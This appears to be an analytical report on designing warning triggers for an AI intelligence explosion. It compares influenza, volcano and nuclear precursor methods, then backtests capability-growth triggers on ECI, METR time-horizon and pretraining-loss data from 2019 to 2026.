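Several public agencies already have to warn of events too rare to fit weights to. Influenza pandemics occur only a few times a century, the volcanic field of Campi Flegrei near Naples last erupted in 1538, and US nuclear plants have had one core-damage accident since 1969. Each field sets its weights differently, and later events give some evidence of how well the methods work.

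### Scoring animal influenza viruses

In 2010, the year after a new influenza virus caused a pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began to develop the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool. It covers influenza A viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. Experts use it to judge the risk that a virus will start to spread from person to person (emergence) and how badly it would then affect public health (impact).

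*Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* (Trock, Burke and Cox, 2015) describes how CDC set the weights. Specialists agreed on ten risk elements, including whether the virus has infected people, whether it spreads between laboratory animals and how well it binds to human cells. They then judged how important each element was to emergence and to impact. For emergence, 27 of 29 experts put human infections in the top category. For impact, 26 put disease severity there.

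CDC converted the agreed order into rank-order centroid weights, partly because experts find it hard to give numerical weights to so many elements. With ten elements, the top three receive weights of 0.29, 0.19 and 0.14. The formula gives the last element 0.01, but the published tables use 0.001, an error that lowers a virus's score by less than 0.1. Specialists score each virus from 1 to 10 on the elements they know best. CDC then multiplies each element's average score by its weight and adds up the results.

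| Virus | Emergence score | Impact score | Average without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu (Vietnam, 2004) | 5.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Variant H3N2 swine flu (Indiana, 2011) | 6.5 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| H1N1 from a North American duck | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Each virus's ten element scores are the same for both questions, so the swine virus ranks above H5N1 for emergence and below it for impact only because the weights differ. The duck virus, which CDC included as an example of low risk, ranks last under any weights.

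When H7N9 bird flu began infecting people in China in 2013, missing data caused more trouble than the weights did. CDC did not yet know whether the virus spread between laboratory animals, the second most important element for emergence. Burke and Trock (2018), in *Use of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool for Prepandemic Preparedness*, report that the emergence score would be 5.2, 6.4 or 7.0, depending on whether CDC entered 1, 7 or 10 for that element. Laboratory results a month later supported a 7. An AI analyst faces the same problem when models reach a benchmark's ceiling and further growth can't be measured. Entering a low value for that growth would make the result more reassuring than the evidence justifies.

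Burke and Trock had reason to expect a 7, because the missing element had correlated with human infections, receptor binding and genetic variation in earlier assessments. But the designers wanted the elements to be independent, and the correlation means the total counts some evidence twice.

New data can also lower a score. US cases of the swine virus rose from 12 in 2011 to 309 in 2012, but its emergence score fell from 6.5 to 6.1 and its impact score from 5.4 to 4.5. Blood tests had shown that many adults already had antibodies against it.

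CDC assessed 14 viruses from 2011 to 2017, and none of them has caused a pandemic. In 2024 it assessed an H5N1 virus from a human case in Texas and put it in the moderate category, while stating that the tool "does not predict future pandemics" (CDC, 2024). The 2009 pandemic came before the tool existed, so there is no pandemic to check its sensitivity against. Years without a pandemic don't test the scores much either, because CDC doesn't attach probabilities to them. Trock and colleagues warn that the numbers may seem more precise than they are.

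The tool is still useful because CDC mainly needs to decide which viruses deserve attention first, and a ranking is enough for that. *Pandemic risk characterisation of zoonotic influenza A viruses* applies a similar World Health Organization tool, with the same kind of weights, to 11 viruses. The score is only one consideration, though. When US officials chose an H5N1 strain for the national vaccine stockpile, they took the one with the third-highest score, partly because of production deadlines and contracts.

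### Forecasting eruptions at Campi Flegrei

Campi Flegrei is a wide volcanic depression with several hundred thousand inhabitants. Chronicles describe decades of rising ground, earthquakes and changing gas vents before the 1538 eruption, but nobody has taken instrumental measurements in the lead-up to an eruption there. The ground began to rise again in the 1950s, and during a crisis in 1982–84 about 40,000 people had to leave the town of Pozzuoli.

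Selva, Marzocchi and colleagues (2012), in *Operational eruption forecasting at high-risk volcanoes*, built a forecasting model that splits the problem into three stages:

P(eruption) = P(unrest) × P(magma | unrest) × P(eruption | magma and unrest)

Each forecast covers one month. Unrest means activity above the volcano's recent normal level. The second stage concerns whether the cause is moving magma or something else, such as hot fluids underground.

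About 30 experts set the inputs in five elicitation sessions over roughly five years. They chose what to monitor, the thresholds and the weights, but gave no probabilities, because the organisers thought many volcanologists were unused to them. Each expert also awarded one or two points to up to five colleagues for their understanding of the volcano, and an expert's influence depended on the points received. Under Cooke's model, it would have depended on tested accuracy instead. When Selva and colleagues repeated the calculation giving every expert equal influence, they got similar median thresholds but wider ranges.

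The thresholds are gradual. At the first stage, uplift of less than 2 cm in three months is normal, more than 6 cm is fully anomalous, and anything in between is partly anomalous. At the magma stage, the range is 5 to 15 cm. The weights at that stage are 1 for uplift, 0.9 for deep earthquakes, 0.2 for new fractures and 0.1 for a change in the magmatic component of the gas. A simple function converts the weighted anomalies into a probability.

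The experts' views converged a great deal. The threshold range for the monthly uplift that would indicate unrest narrowed from 1 to 50 cm in the first session to 0.7 to 1.3 cm in the last. Seminars and discussion helped the group agree on definitions, but no eruption occurred during those years to test the agreed thresholds. For the final stage, the experts mostly chose yes-or-no signs such as accelerating earthquakes, partly because they had no pre-eruption measurements on which to base finer thresholds.

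For months without anomalies, the model uses a base rate. In a worldwide database, about one in six periods of unrest at similar volcanoes ended in an eruption. Selva and colleagues assumed that magma causes half of all unrest, which raises the rate to one in three for magmatic unrest. They gave this figure the weight of a single observation and combined it with the local record since 1981, which has no eruptions in an estimated 3.7 magmatic episodes. The result is about 12%. Multiplying the probabilities of the three stages, 2.7% × 50% × 12%, gives a 0.16% probability of eruption in the next month.

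During unrest, the model switches to the expert-set thresholds and weights. Selva and colleagues applied them to data from 1981 to 2010. From mid-1982 the estimated probability of an eruption within a month was about 20%. It peaked at nearly 40% in the summer of 1983 and did not fall to around 10% until late 1984, but no eruption occurred. If the probability had really been 20% a month for two years, the chance of no eruption would have been only 0.5% (0.8²⁴), so the model very probably overestimated the danger. The experts already knew about this crisis when they set the thresholds, so the model should have done well on it. Selva and colleagues point out that the high values match what some volcanologists believed at the time, but this only shows that the model reproduces expert opinion. The evacuation may still have been right, since a much lower probability could justify moving 40,000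 people.

The current uplift began in 2005, and activity has increased in recent years. Ferrara, Marzocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the evolution of volcanic unrest*, recalibrated the model with newer elicitations. For most of 2023, the recalibrated model gave magma a lower probability than other causes of the unrest. Magma became the more probable cause twice, in August and September, but none of the anomalies that the experts expect shortly before an eruption appeared, so the 2023 unrest did not test the weights for the final stage. In December 2025, the European Geosciences Union's *Living with a restless giant* (2025) still described an eruption as a remote possibility.

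### The prosecutor's fallacy

The ground at Campi Flegrei has risen repeatedly since the 1950s without an eruption. Someone who studied only the 1538 eruption there might take rising ground as stronger evidence of a coming eruption than it is.

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how easily this mistake can happen in ecology. Ecologists try to detect when a lake, reef or animal population is approaching a tipping point. Two common signals are larger fluctuations (rising variance) and successive measurements becoming more alike (rising autocorrelation). Both should appear when conditions slowly deteriorate.

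Boettiger and Hastings simulated 1,000 populations in constant conditions, with births and deaths occurring at random, and 266 collapsed by chance. Just before those collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in the simulations as a whole, because a run of bad luck long enough to destroy a population also looks like a trend. A researcher who had only the 266 collapses might mistakenly conclude that these increases were signs of an approaching tipping point.

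The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the probability that an innocent person would match the evidence with the probability that a person who matches it is innocent. Making the same mistake with a warning sign gives it too much weight. Suppose variance rose before 80% of known collapses. If it also rose in 60% of stable periods, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3 and the weight 0.3.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of the specific process that leads to a tipping point, and it gave no false warnings for the 266 populations. They caution that the bias can still affect such models, and that only repeated experiments avoid it entirely. The volcano database reduces the problem by including unrest that ended without an eruption.

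AI data have the opposite gap because they cover only periods without an intelligence explosion. But an analyst could still commit the fallacy by estimating sensitivities from technologies famous for taking off, or by choosing indicators because they rose before AI's fastest known bursts of progress.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns from events that could have led to core damage but didn't. It began its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. A review committee had already recommended this kind of analysis the year before. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method.

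Plants have to report certain faults and shutdowns, and an initial screening removes about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts mark the failed equipment as failed in a risk model of the plant and keep the usual failure probabilities for everything else. The model then gives the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. For a fault that didn't shut the reactor down, analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event is generally a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

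As a simplified example, suppose a plant that loses outside power needs at least one of two backup generators, and each fails independently 2% of the time. The probability that both fail is 0.04%. If one is already broken, the probability of losing all power is 2%, or 50 times as high. An analyst can calculate this from tests of individual generators, without any record of past meltdowns.

Real failures are often connected. At the Rancho Seco plant in 1978, a failed power supply for instruments led to the loss of the main feedwater. Misleading readings then suggested that the steam generators had enough water, so the operators were slow to open the emergency supply. The NRC puts the probability of core damage at 30%. The highest figure on its list is 40%, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, where an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set cables alight and one reactor lost all its emergency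 core cooling.

The NRC's list allows a rough check of these estimates. It contains 41 significant precursors from 1969 to 1979, and their probabilities add up to about 1.0 expected core-damage accidents. One occurred, at Three Mile Island, which is not on the list because its core was damaged. The probabilities of the 16 significant precursors since then add up to only 0.06, and no accident followed. The agreement is encouraging but weak, since one observed accident is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. The 1969 to 1979 total also depends heavily on Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, which together contribute 0.7. The NRC acknowledges that its simplified early calculations may have overestimated some risks, while its early screening probably missed some precursors.

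The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period. None was significant; the last significant precursor was in 2002. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk, so a simple count of precursors would be a poor measure of risk.

### What AI has instead

AI has no model as well tested as the NRC's, and experts still disagree about how much diminishing returns and hardware limits would slow progress. A reactor analyst can test a pump separately and knows how its failure would affect the plant. METR's trials of developer speed are the nearest equivalent to testing a pump, but even a precise result would not show how much faster the whole research process becomes.

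The three-stage structure used at Campi Flegrei would carry over more easily. For AI, experts could judge whether progress has sped up, whether AI rather than extra chips or staff is causing the speed-up, and whether the speed-up will sustain itself. Capability data would help answer the first question and company records the second. Only the third depends entirely on cases that nobody has seen. The experts could set thresholds for each stage in advance, which would also show where they disagree. But the 1982–84 results are a reason not to trust the final probability just because a panel has reached consensus.

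AI also has no equivalent of the other volcanoes, because earlier technologies that grew quickly could not take over the research needed to improve them. An analyst could still calculate a base rate from those technologies, but the result would depend mainly on which ones the analyst judged similar enough to include.

Scores like the CDC's could help a regulator decide which AI company to inspect first, but not whether to halt development, because that decision requires a probability.

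Near misses, in which progress speeds up and then levels off, are the most promising source of new evidence. The acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 may turn out to be one. At a nuclear plant, analysts know which other safeguards would have had to fail before the core was damaged. In AI, limited hardware, long training runs and research tasks that still need people might all slow an explosion, but nobody knows by how much. Companies could record the size and apparent cause of every marked speed-up, and what ended it. Analysts would need records of the speed-ups that levelled off as much as those that continued. They could also re-examine the records once they had better models, much as the NRC analysed events from the decade before its programme began.

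## Backtests on public capability data, 2019 to 2026

In 2024, AI capabilities began to improve almost twice as fast as before. The main cause appears to have been a new way of training models. AI systems were still far too weak to take over research, so the speed-up is a good test for false alarms. A backtest applies a candidate trigger to past data to see when it would have fired. Analysts have run several on the two longest public series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

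### How the ECI works

Because single benchmarks soon reach their ceiling, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many of them into one long series. They assumed that each model has a single capability C and each benchmark a single difficulty D, and that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope α determines how steeply scores rise as models improve. Suppose a model's successor raises capability from 2.0 to 2.5, which is roughly a year's progress. On three invented benchmarks with a slope of 2, the scores change as follows:

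| Difficulty D | Score at C = 2.0 | Score at C = 2.5 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easy) | 98% | 99% | 1 |
| 1.5 (medium) | 73% | 88% | 15 |
| 2.5 (hard) | 27% | 50% | 23 |

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit those scores. The fit can compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models link their benchmarks. It does not use the models' dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

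Epoch AI publishes a continually updated version. Its *Methodology* describes a more elaborate fit, which allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The size of a point is arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the growth rate in points means nothing by itself, but a change in the rate indicates faster or slower progress. The backtests therefore use the slope ratio, which is the growth rate after a break in the trend divided by the rate before it.

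### The weights inside the index

An index that combines dozens of benchmarks already weights them. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the data instead of setting it by hand, and the same fit determines how much each benchmark counts. In Ho and colleagues' version, a benchmark on which a model scores 50% has about 28 times as much influence on the model's capability estimate as an equally steep one on which it scores 95%, because a large difference in capability changes a score near the ceiling very little. The current version treats scores near the ceiling as less noisy, which reduces the ratio to roughly five.

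These weights are suited to predicting benchmark scores, but nobody chose them to detect an intelligence explosion. The 38 benchmarks include TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. Someone watching for AI that improves AI would probably want SWE-Bench Verified to count for more. The fit gives it more influence only if its scores separate the models better.

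The weights also depend on how designers group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight. They tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by refitting the model 100 times on random subsets. Average growth was between 0.43 and 0.64 capability units a year in 95% of the fits, compared with 0.55 on the full set, so the choice affects the average rate moderately. The test did not cover the size of the 2024 break.

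A single capability number also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-Bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images. If a company's models became much better at AI research and little else, the index would show only part of the improvement.

### Time horizons and the thin early record

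METR's series avoids the problem of combining benchmarks by expressing capability as a length of time. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. In the METR results that Epoch AI used for its trend analysis, the time horizon was about 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, 9 seconds for GPT-3 in 2020, and 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. It reached 39 minutes with o1 in December 2024 and 4.8 hours (interval 1.8 to 20 hours) with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

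The time horizon grows exponentially, so analysts measure its growth by its doubling time. If the doubling time falls from eight months to four, the slope ratio is 2.

Both series have very little data from before 2023. The METR results include no model between GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so they cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down in those years. Ho and colleagues left the earlier period out of their main analysis because they had only a handful of models from 2019 to 2023. Epoch AI later relaxed its rules to include models with as few as three benchmark results, but still found only two data points for 2019 and 2020, and started its analysis in December 2021. The scores soon after that date are still imprecise. GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scores 118.6 with an interval from 104 to 122, which covers more than a year of progress at any rate seen since. A backtest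 nominally covering 2019 to 2026 therefore tests an ECI trigger on only about four and a half years of data.

The two series are also less independent than their different methods suggest. Ho and colleagues found that, across models with both measurements, the capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A trigger on one will usually fire when a trigger on the other does, so an analyst should not simply add their full weights.

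### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for accelerations by fitting two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to data on frontier models, those that were the best available at release. They estimated the date of the breakpoint and both slopes from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope was at least twice the first, and they also tried this rule on simulated data.

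On the real data, the breakpoint fell in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units per year before then and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95, which was just below the trigger's threshold. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise on the ECI with 149 models released up to December 2025, of which 17 had set a new record. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI then drew 2,000 random samples from the data, with replacement. In about 90% of them, two lines scored better than a single line on the Akaike criterion, which penalises a model for extra parameters. On the Bayesian criterion, which is usually stricter, they did so in about 80%.

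The trend fairly clearly bent, but the size of the change is much less certain. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. With 17 data points, one or two unusual models can change either estimate substantially.

The time horizon series shows a similar change. In Epoch AI's fit, its growth rate rose by 40% in October 2024. METR originally estimated that the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold increase in growth rate, and Ho and colleagues cite this estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, notes that the original estimate was based on only six models. The update added longer tasks and more recent models, and put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, half the original seven.

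### Eight curves and four metrics

An acceleration can be described by two lines with a bend, or by a curve whose growth rate rises continuously, as it would in an intelligence explosion. A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so it is fairer to compare how well each one predicts data that the analyst held back.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. The first was a straight line, and the second was a line that could bend. The third, the reasoning split, used one line for reasoning models and another for all other models. The remaining five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a line with a small logarithmic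 term to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

The procedure, called expanding-window cross-validation, imitates a forecaster who learns as time passes. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, predicted the scores of models from the next six months, and recorded the error. It then added one data point at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again, until it reached the end of the data. It ranked the curve with the lowest average error first. To check how robust each result was, Epoch AI repeated the comparison with individual data points left out. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

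Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Companies train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

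The jump helps to explain why the split did so well, because two separate lines can start at different heights. Two joined lines cannot jump, so they have to bend early to reach the higher level in time, which is probably why the fitted break falls in April, five months before the first reasoning model. But the split also had an advantage over the other curves, because Epoch AI chose the dividing line knowing that reasoning models had mattered, which a forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have known.

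WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. This could matter a great deal because writing machine-learning code is closer to AI research than most benchmark tasks are. Epoch AI suggests the format may be responsible, because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained them for those conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. The three metrics that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

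Epoch AI could not determine the shape of the acceleration. On individual metrics, several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well as the split. The difference matters for a warning because the split implies a step up to a new steady pace, while an accelerating curve implies that progress will keep getting faster.

### Why 2024 was not an intelligence explosion

The best argument against automated research as the cause is that the models of the time could do so little. When the trend bent in April 2024, every model in METR's results had a time horizon under nine minutes. They could help a programmer with small pieces of code, but could not run a research project.

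Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation, however. Epoch AI's later data on the ECI frontier lists record scores for non-reasoning models separately. Those records rose by 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The individual scores are uncertain by several points, but progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up too. Epoch AI warns that several changes came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. None of these changes requires AI to do the research.

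### What candidate triggers would have done

No intelligence explosion occurred in 2024, so any trigger that fires on that year's data gives a false alarm. The table compares a rule that fires when growth reaches 1.5 times its earlier rate with one that requires growth to double.

| Series and method | Slope ratio | 1.5-fold rule | Twofold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score from 2023, two lines (Ho and colleagues) | 1.95 | fires | silent |
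| The same with earlier models | about 1.7 | fires | silent |
| ECI from December 2021, two lines (Epoch AI) | 1.85 | fires | silent |
| Time horizon, two lines (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | silent | silent |
| Time horizon, METR's first estimate | 1.75 | fires | silent |
| Time horizon, METR's 2026 update | about 2 | fires | borderline |

The 1.5-fold rule fires on nearly every version of the data. The twofold rule does not fire on most versions, but the margin is narrow. Ho and colleagues' trigger would have fired if the second slope in their fit had been 0.704 instead of 0.689. A regulator could not rely much on such a small margin, especially as Epoch AI's interval for the ratio includes values well above 2.

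A different formula can also reverse the result. An official without statistical software might simply compare each year's rise in the best ECI score with the rise in the year before. Epoch AI's scores give these figures:

| Year | Best score at year's end | Rise during the year | Ratio to previous rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 109.0 | | |
| 2022 | 118.6 | 9.6 | |
| 2023 | 125.8 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
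| 2024 | 142.3 | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 154.0 | 11.7 | 0.7 |

Even the twofold trigger fires at the end of 2024 under this rule. Progress was slow for the rest of 2023 after GPT-4 came out in March, and o1 arrived just before the end of 2024, so the comparison exaggerates the change. The fitted lines smooth out these effects of release timing, but they take longer to respond and their results change as new models arrive. An agency that wrote "growth doubles" into a rule without specifying the calculation could later argue either way about whether the trigger had fired.

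The fitted breakpoint also makes the warning look earlier than it would have been. The fits that place the break in April 2024 use data up to late 2025, but an analyst working in April 2024 would have seen a frontier that had barely moved for a year. Ho and colleagues also extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress, so the older data showed no sign of the faster pace.

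### Trends since 2024

The public index has grown steadily since the step up in 2024. Epoch AI's data on the frontier, with scores into August 2026, show a linear rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Most of the improvement in early 2026 fits the same line. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and by 15.0 from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On these figures, a trigger that compared the first half of 2026 with the preceding trend would not have fired.

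Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, from late November 2026, gives the latest estimate of Epoch AI's frontier trend as 16.6 points a year. That is about 1.2 times the 14 points a year estimated before, a ratio too small for either rule. The difference may come from the models released in the autumn or from a new fit of the index.

METR's time horizon can no longer show whether progress sped up in 2026. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, well within the margin of error, and on or slightly below it at 80%. Its other scores suggest that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced soon afterwards, had a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's set took 30 hours.

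Todd also compared Mythos on two versions of the capability index. On AECI, Anthropic's internal version, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and autonomous tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch AI's. If so, whether a model looks like an acceleration can depend on which benchmarks an index includes. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's scores. Todd thought a chance result or an unusually large training run was a more likely explanation for Mythos than a feedback loop.

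### Pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed an indicator that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and later through reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts at the end of pretraining. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token (e^−0.99), and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. Perplexity, another common way to report it, is e raised to the power of the loss.

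Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures for models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, and argued that developers should use this measure for shared safety standards. All the models were tested on internal OpenAI code that the company had kept out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76.

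*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Neither the 1.5-fold nor the twofold rule would have fired on this series in 2024, but both would have fired in 2026. The public ECI shows almost the reverse, with a break in 2024 and steady growth in the first half of 2026.

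The loss missed the 2024 shift because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and a list of drawbacks. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives these figures from it:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
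|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both reasoning models. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

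A backtest would score the loss-based trigger as correct for not firing in 2024, since there was no explosion. That score would be misleading. The trigger did not fire because it could not detect the improvement, and it would also fail to fire if AI systems sped up their own development through reinforcement learning. An indicator that misses most kinds of progress will have few false alarms but low sensitivity.

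The 2026 break is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the series shows little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and renewed gains from GPT-5.3 onwards. He sees the new data as further evidence that progress is accelerating. He also reports a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this, which could distort the earlier part of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

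Even if the break is real, better methods may not have caused it. Loss also falls when a company trains a larger model on more data, and the published chart shows dates but not computation. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would help show whether OpenAI had found more efficient methods or simply used more computation. Even a gain in efficiency could have come from human researchers rather than from AI.

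Different companies' losses are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable. He adds that a company could change the figure through its choice of training setup or test format. If regulators limited the loss, developers might rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

Ivanov estimated how much progress is not captured by loss. For 19 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he calculated the loss of the underlying pretrained model, then fitted the ECI score as a linear function of that loss and the release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall. The result was about the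 same whether he measured loss on code, web text or other material, which eases the worry that OpenAI's figures merely reflect a greater emphasis on code in training.

If that share also holds for the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, and a trigger on loss would register only about half of what drives the ECI. Ivanov doubts his figure would hold under such a limit, because developers would then put all their effort into methods that loss does not measure.

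## What these backtests can and cannot show

A backtest can show roughly how often a trigger would have fired in ordinary times and how late it would have been. It can also show whether anyone could have calculated the trigger at the time, and which indicators disagree.

Part of the lag comes from the trigger's formula. For example, a trigger might fire when growth over the last twelve months is at least double the earlier rate. If the pace of progress suddenly triples, the twelve-month average takes six months to reach double. It takes three months after a fivefold jump and a full year after an exact doubling.

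Publication adds a further delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR added its time horizon on 4 February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current estimates, says that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks and that METR skips some releases entirely. As of 6 October 2026, the page's last logged update was from 8 May, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A trigger based on this page therefore could not have fired in the third quarter of 2026, even if AI progress had sped up. The backtest should record that quarter as missing data, because counting it as a quarter in which the trigger correctly did not fire would make the false alarm rate look too low.

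Indicators can also give conflicting readings for the same months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google published for tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect a trigger based on growth, but Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. A backtest can reveal this conflict, but it can't show which series would respond to an intelligence explosion.

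### Too few quarters

Suppose a trigger never fired in the 32 quarters from 2019 to 2026. Its observed false alarm rate is zero, but its true rate could be well above that. If the true rate is f per quarter and the quarters are independent, the probability of n silent quarters is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f that brings this probability down to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Quarters without a false alarm | Upper bound per quarter | Upper bound per year |
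|---|---|---|
| 16 (2023 to 2026) | 17% | 53% |
| 32 (2019 to 2026) | 9% | 31% |
| 119 (about 30 years) | 2.5% | 10% |

The row for 16 quarters is the more realistic one, since both main series have very little data from before 2023. A trigger that gave no false alarms over those quarters might still give one every other year. To show with the same confidence that a trigger gives a false alarm no more than about once a decade, an agency would need roughly 30 years without one.

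The bound also keeps the weight finite. With a false alarm rate of zero, the likelihood ratio would be infinite, and a single firing would make an explosion certain. With an assumed sensitivity of 90% and the quarterly upper bounds in the table, the likelihood ratio is about 10 for 32 quarters and 5.3 for 16. The weights are the natural logarithms of these ratios, 2.3 and 1.7.

Neighbouring quarters are not independent, however. A trigger based on twelve months of growth uses mostly the same data from one quarter to the next. In the extreme case where the trigger fires in either all four quarters of a year or none, 32 quarters amount to only eight observations, and the upper bound on the chance of firing per quarter rises from 9% to 31%. For 16 quarters, it rises from 17% to 53%. The yearly bounds stay the same in this case, but they rise too if the dependence lasts longer than a year. If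 firing depends on how companies train their models, the record might contain only two independent periods, before and after reasoning models. If the trigger fired in neither period, the chance that the next new training method will set it off could still be as high as 78%.

### Tuning a trigger to the past

These bounds apply only if the analyst chose the trigger before looking at the data. An analyst who tries many triggers and keeps the best one will probably find a rule that fits by chance.

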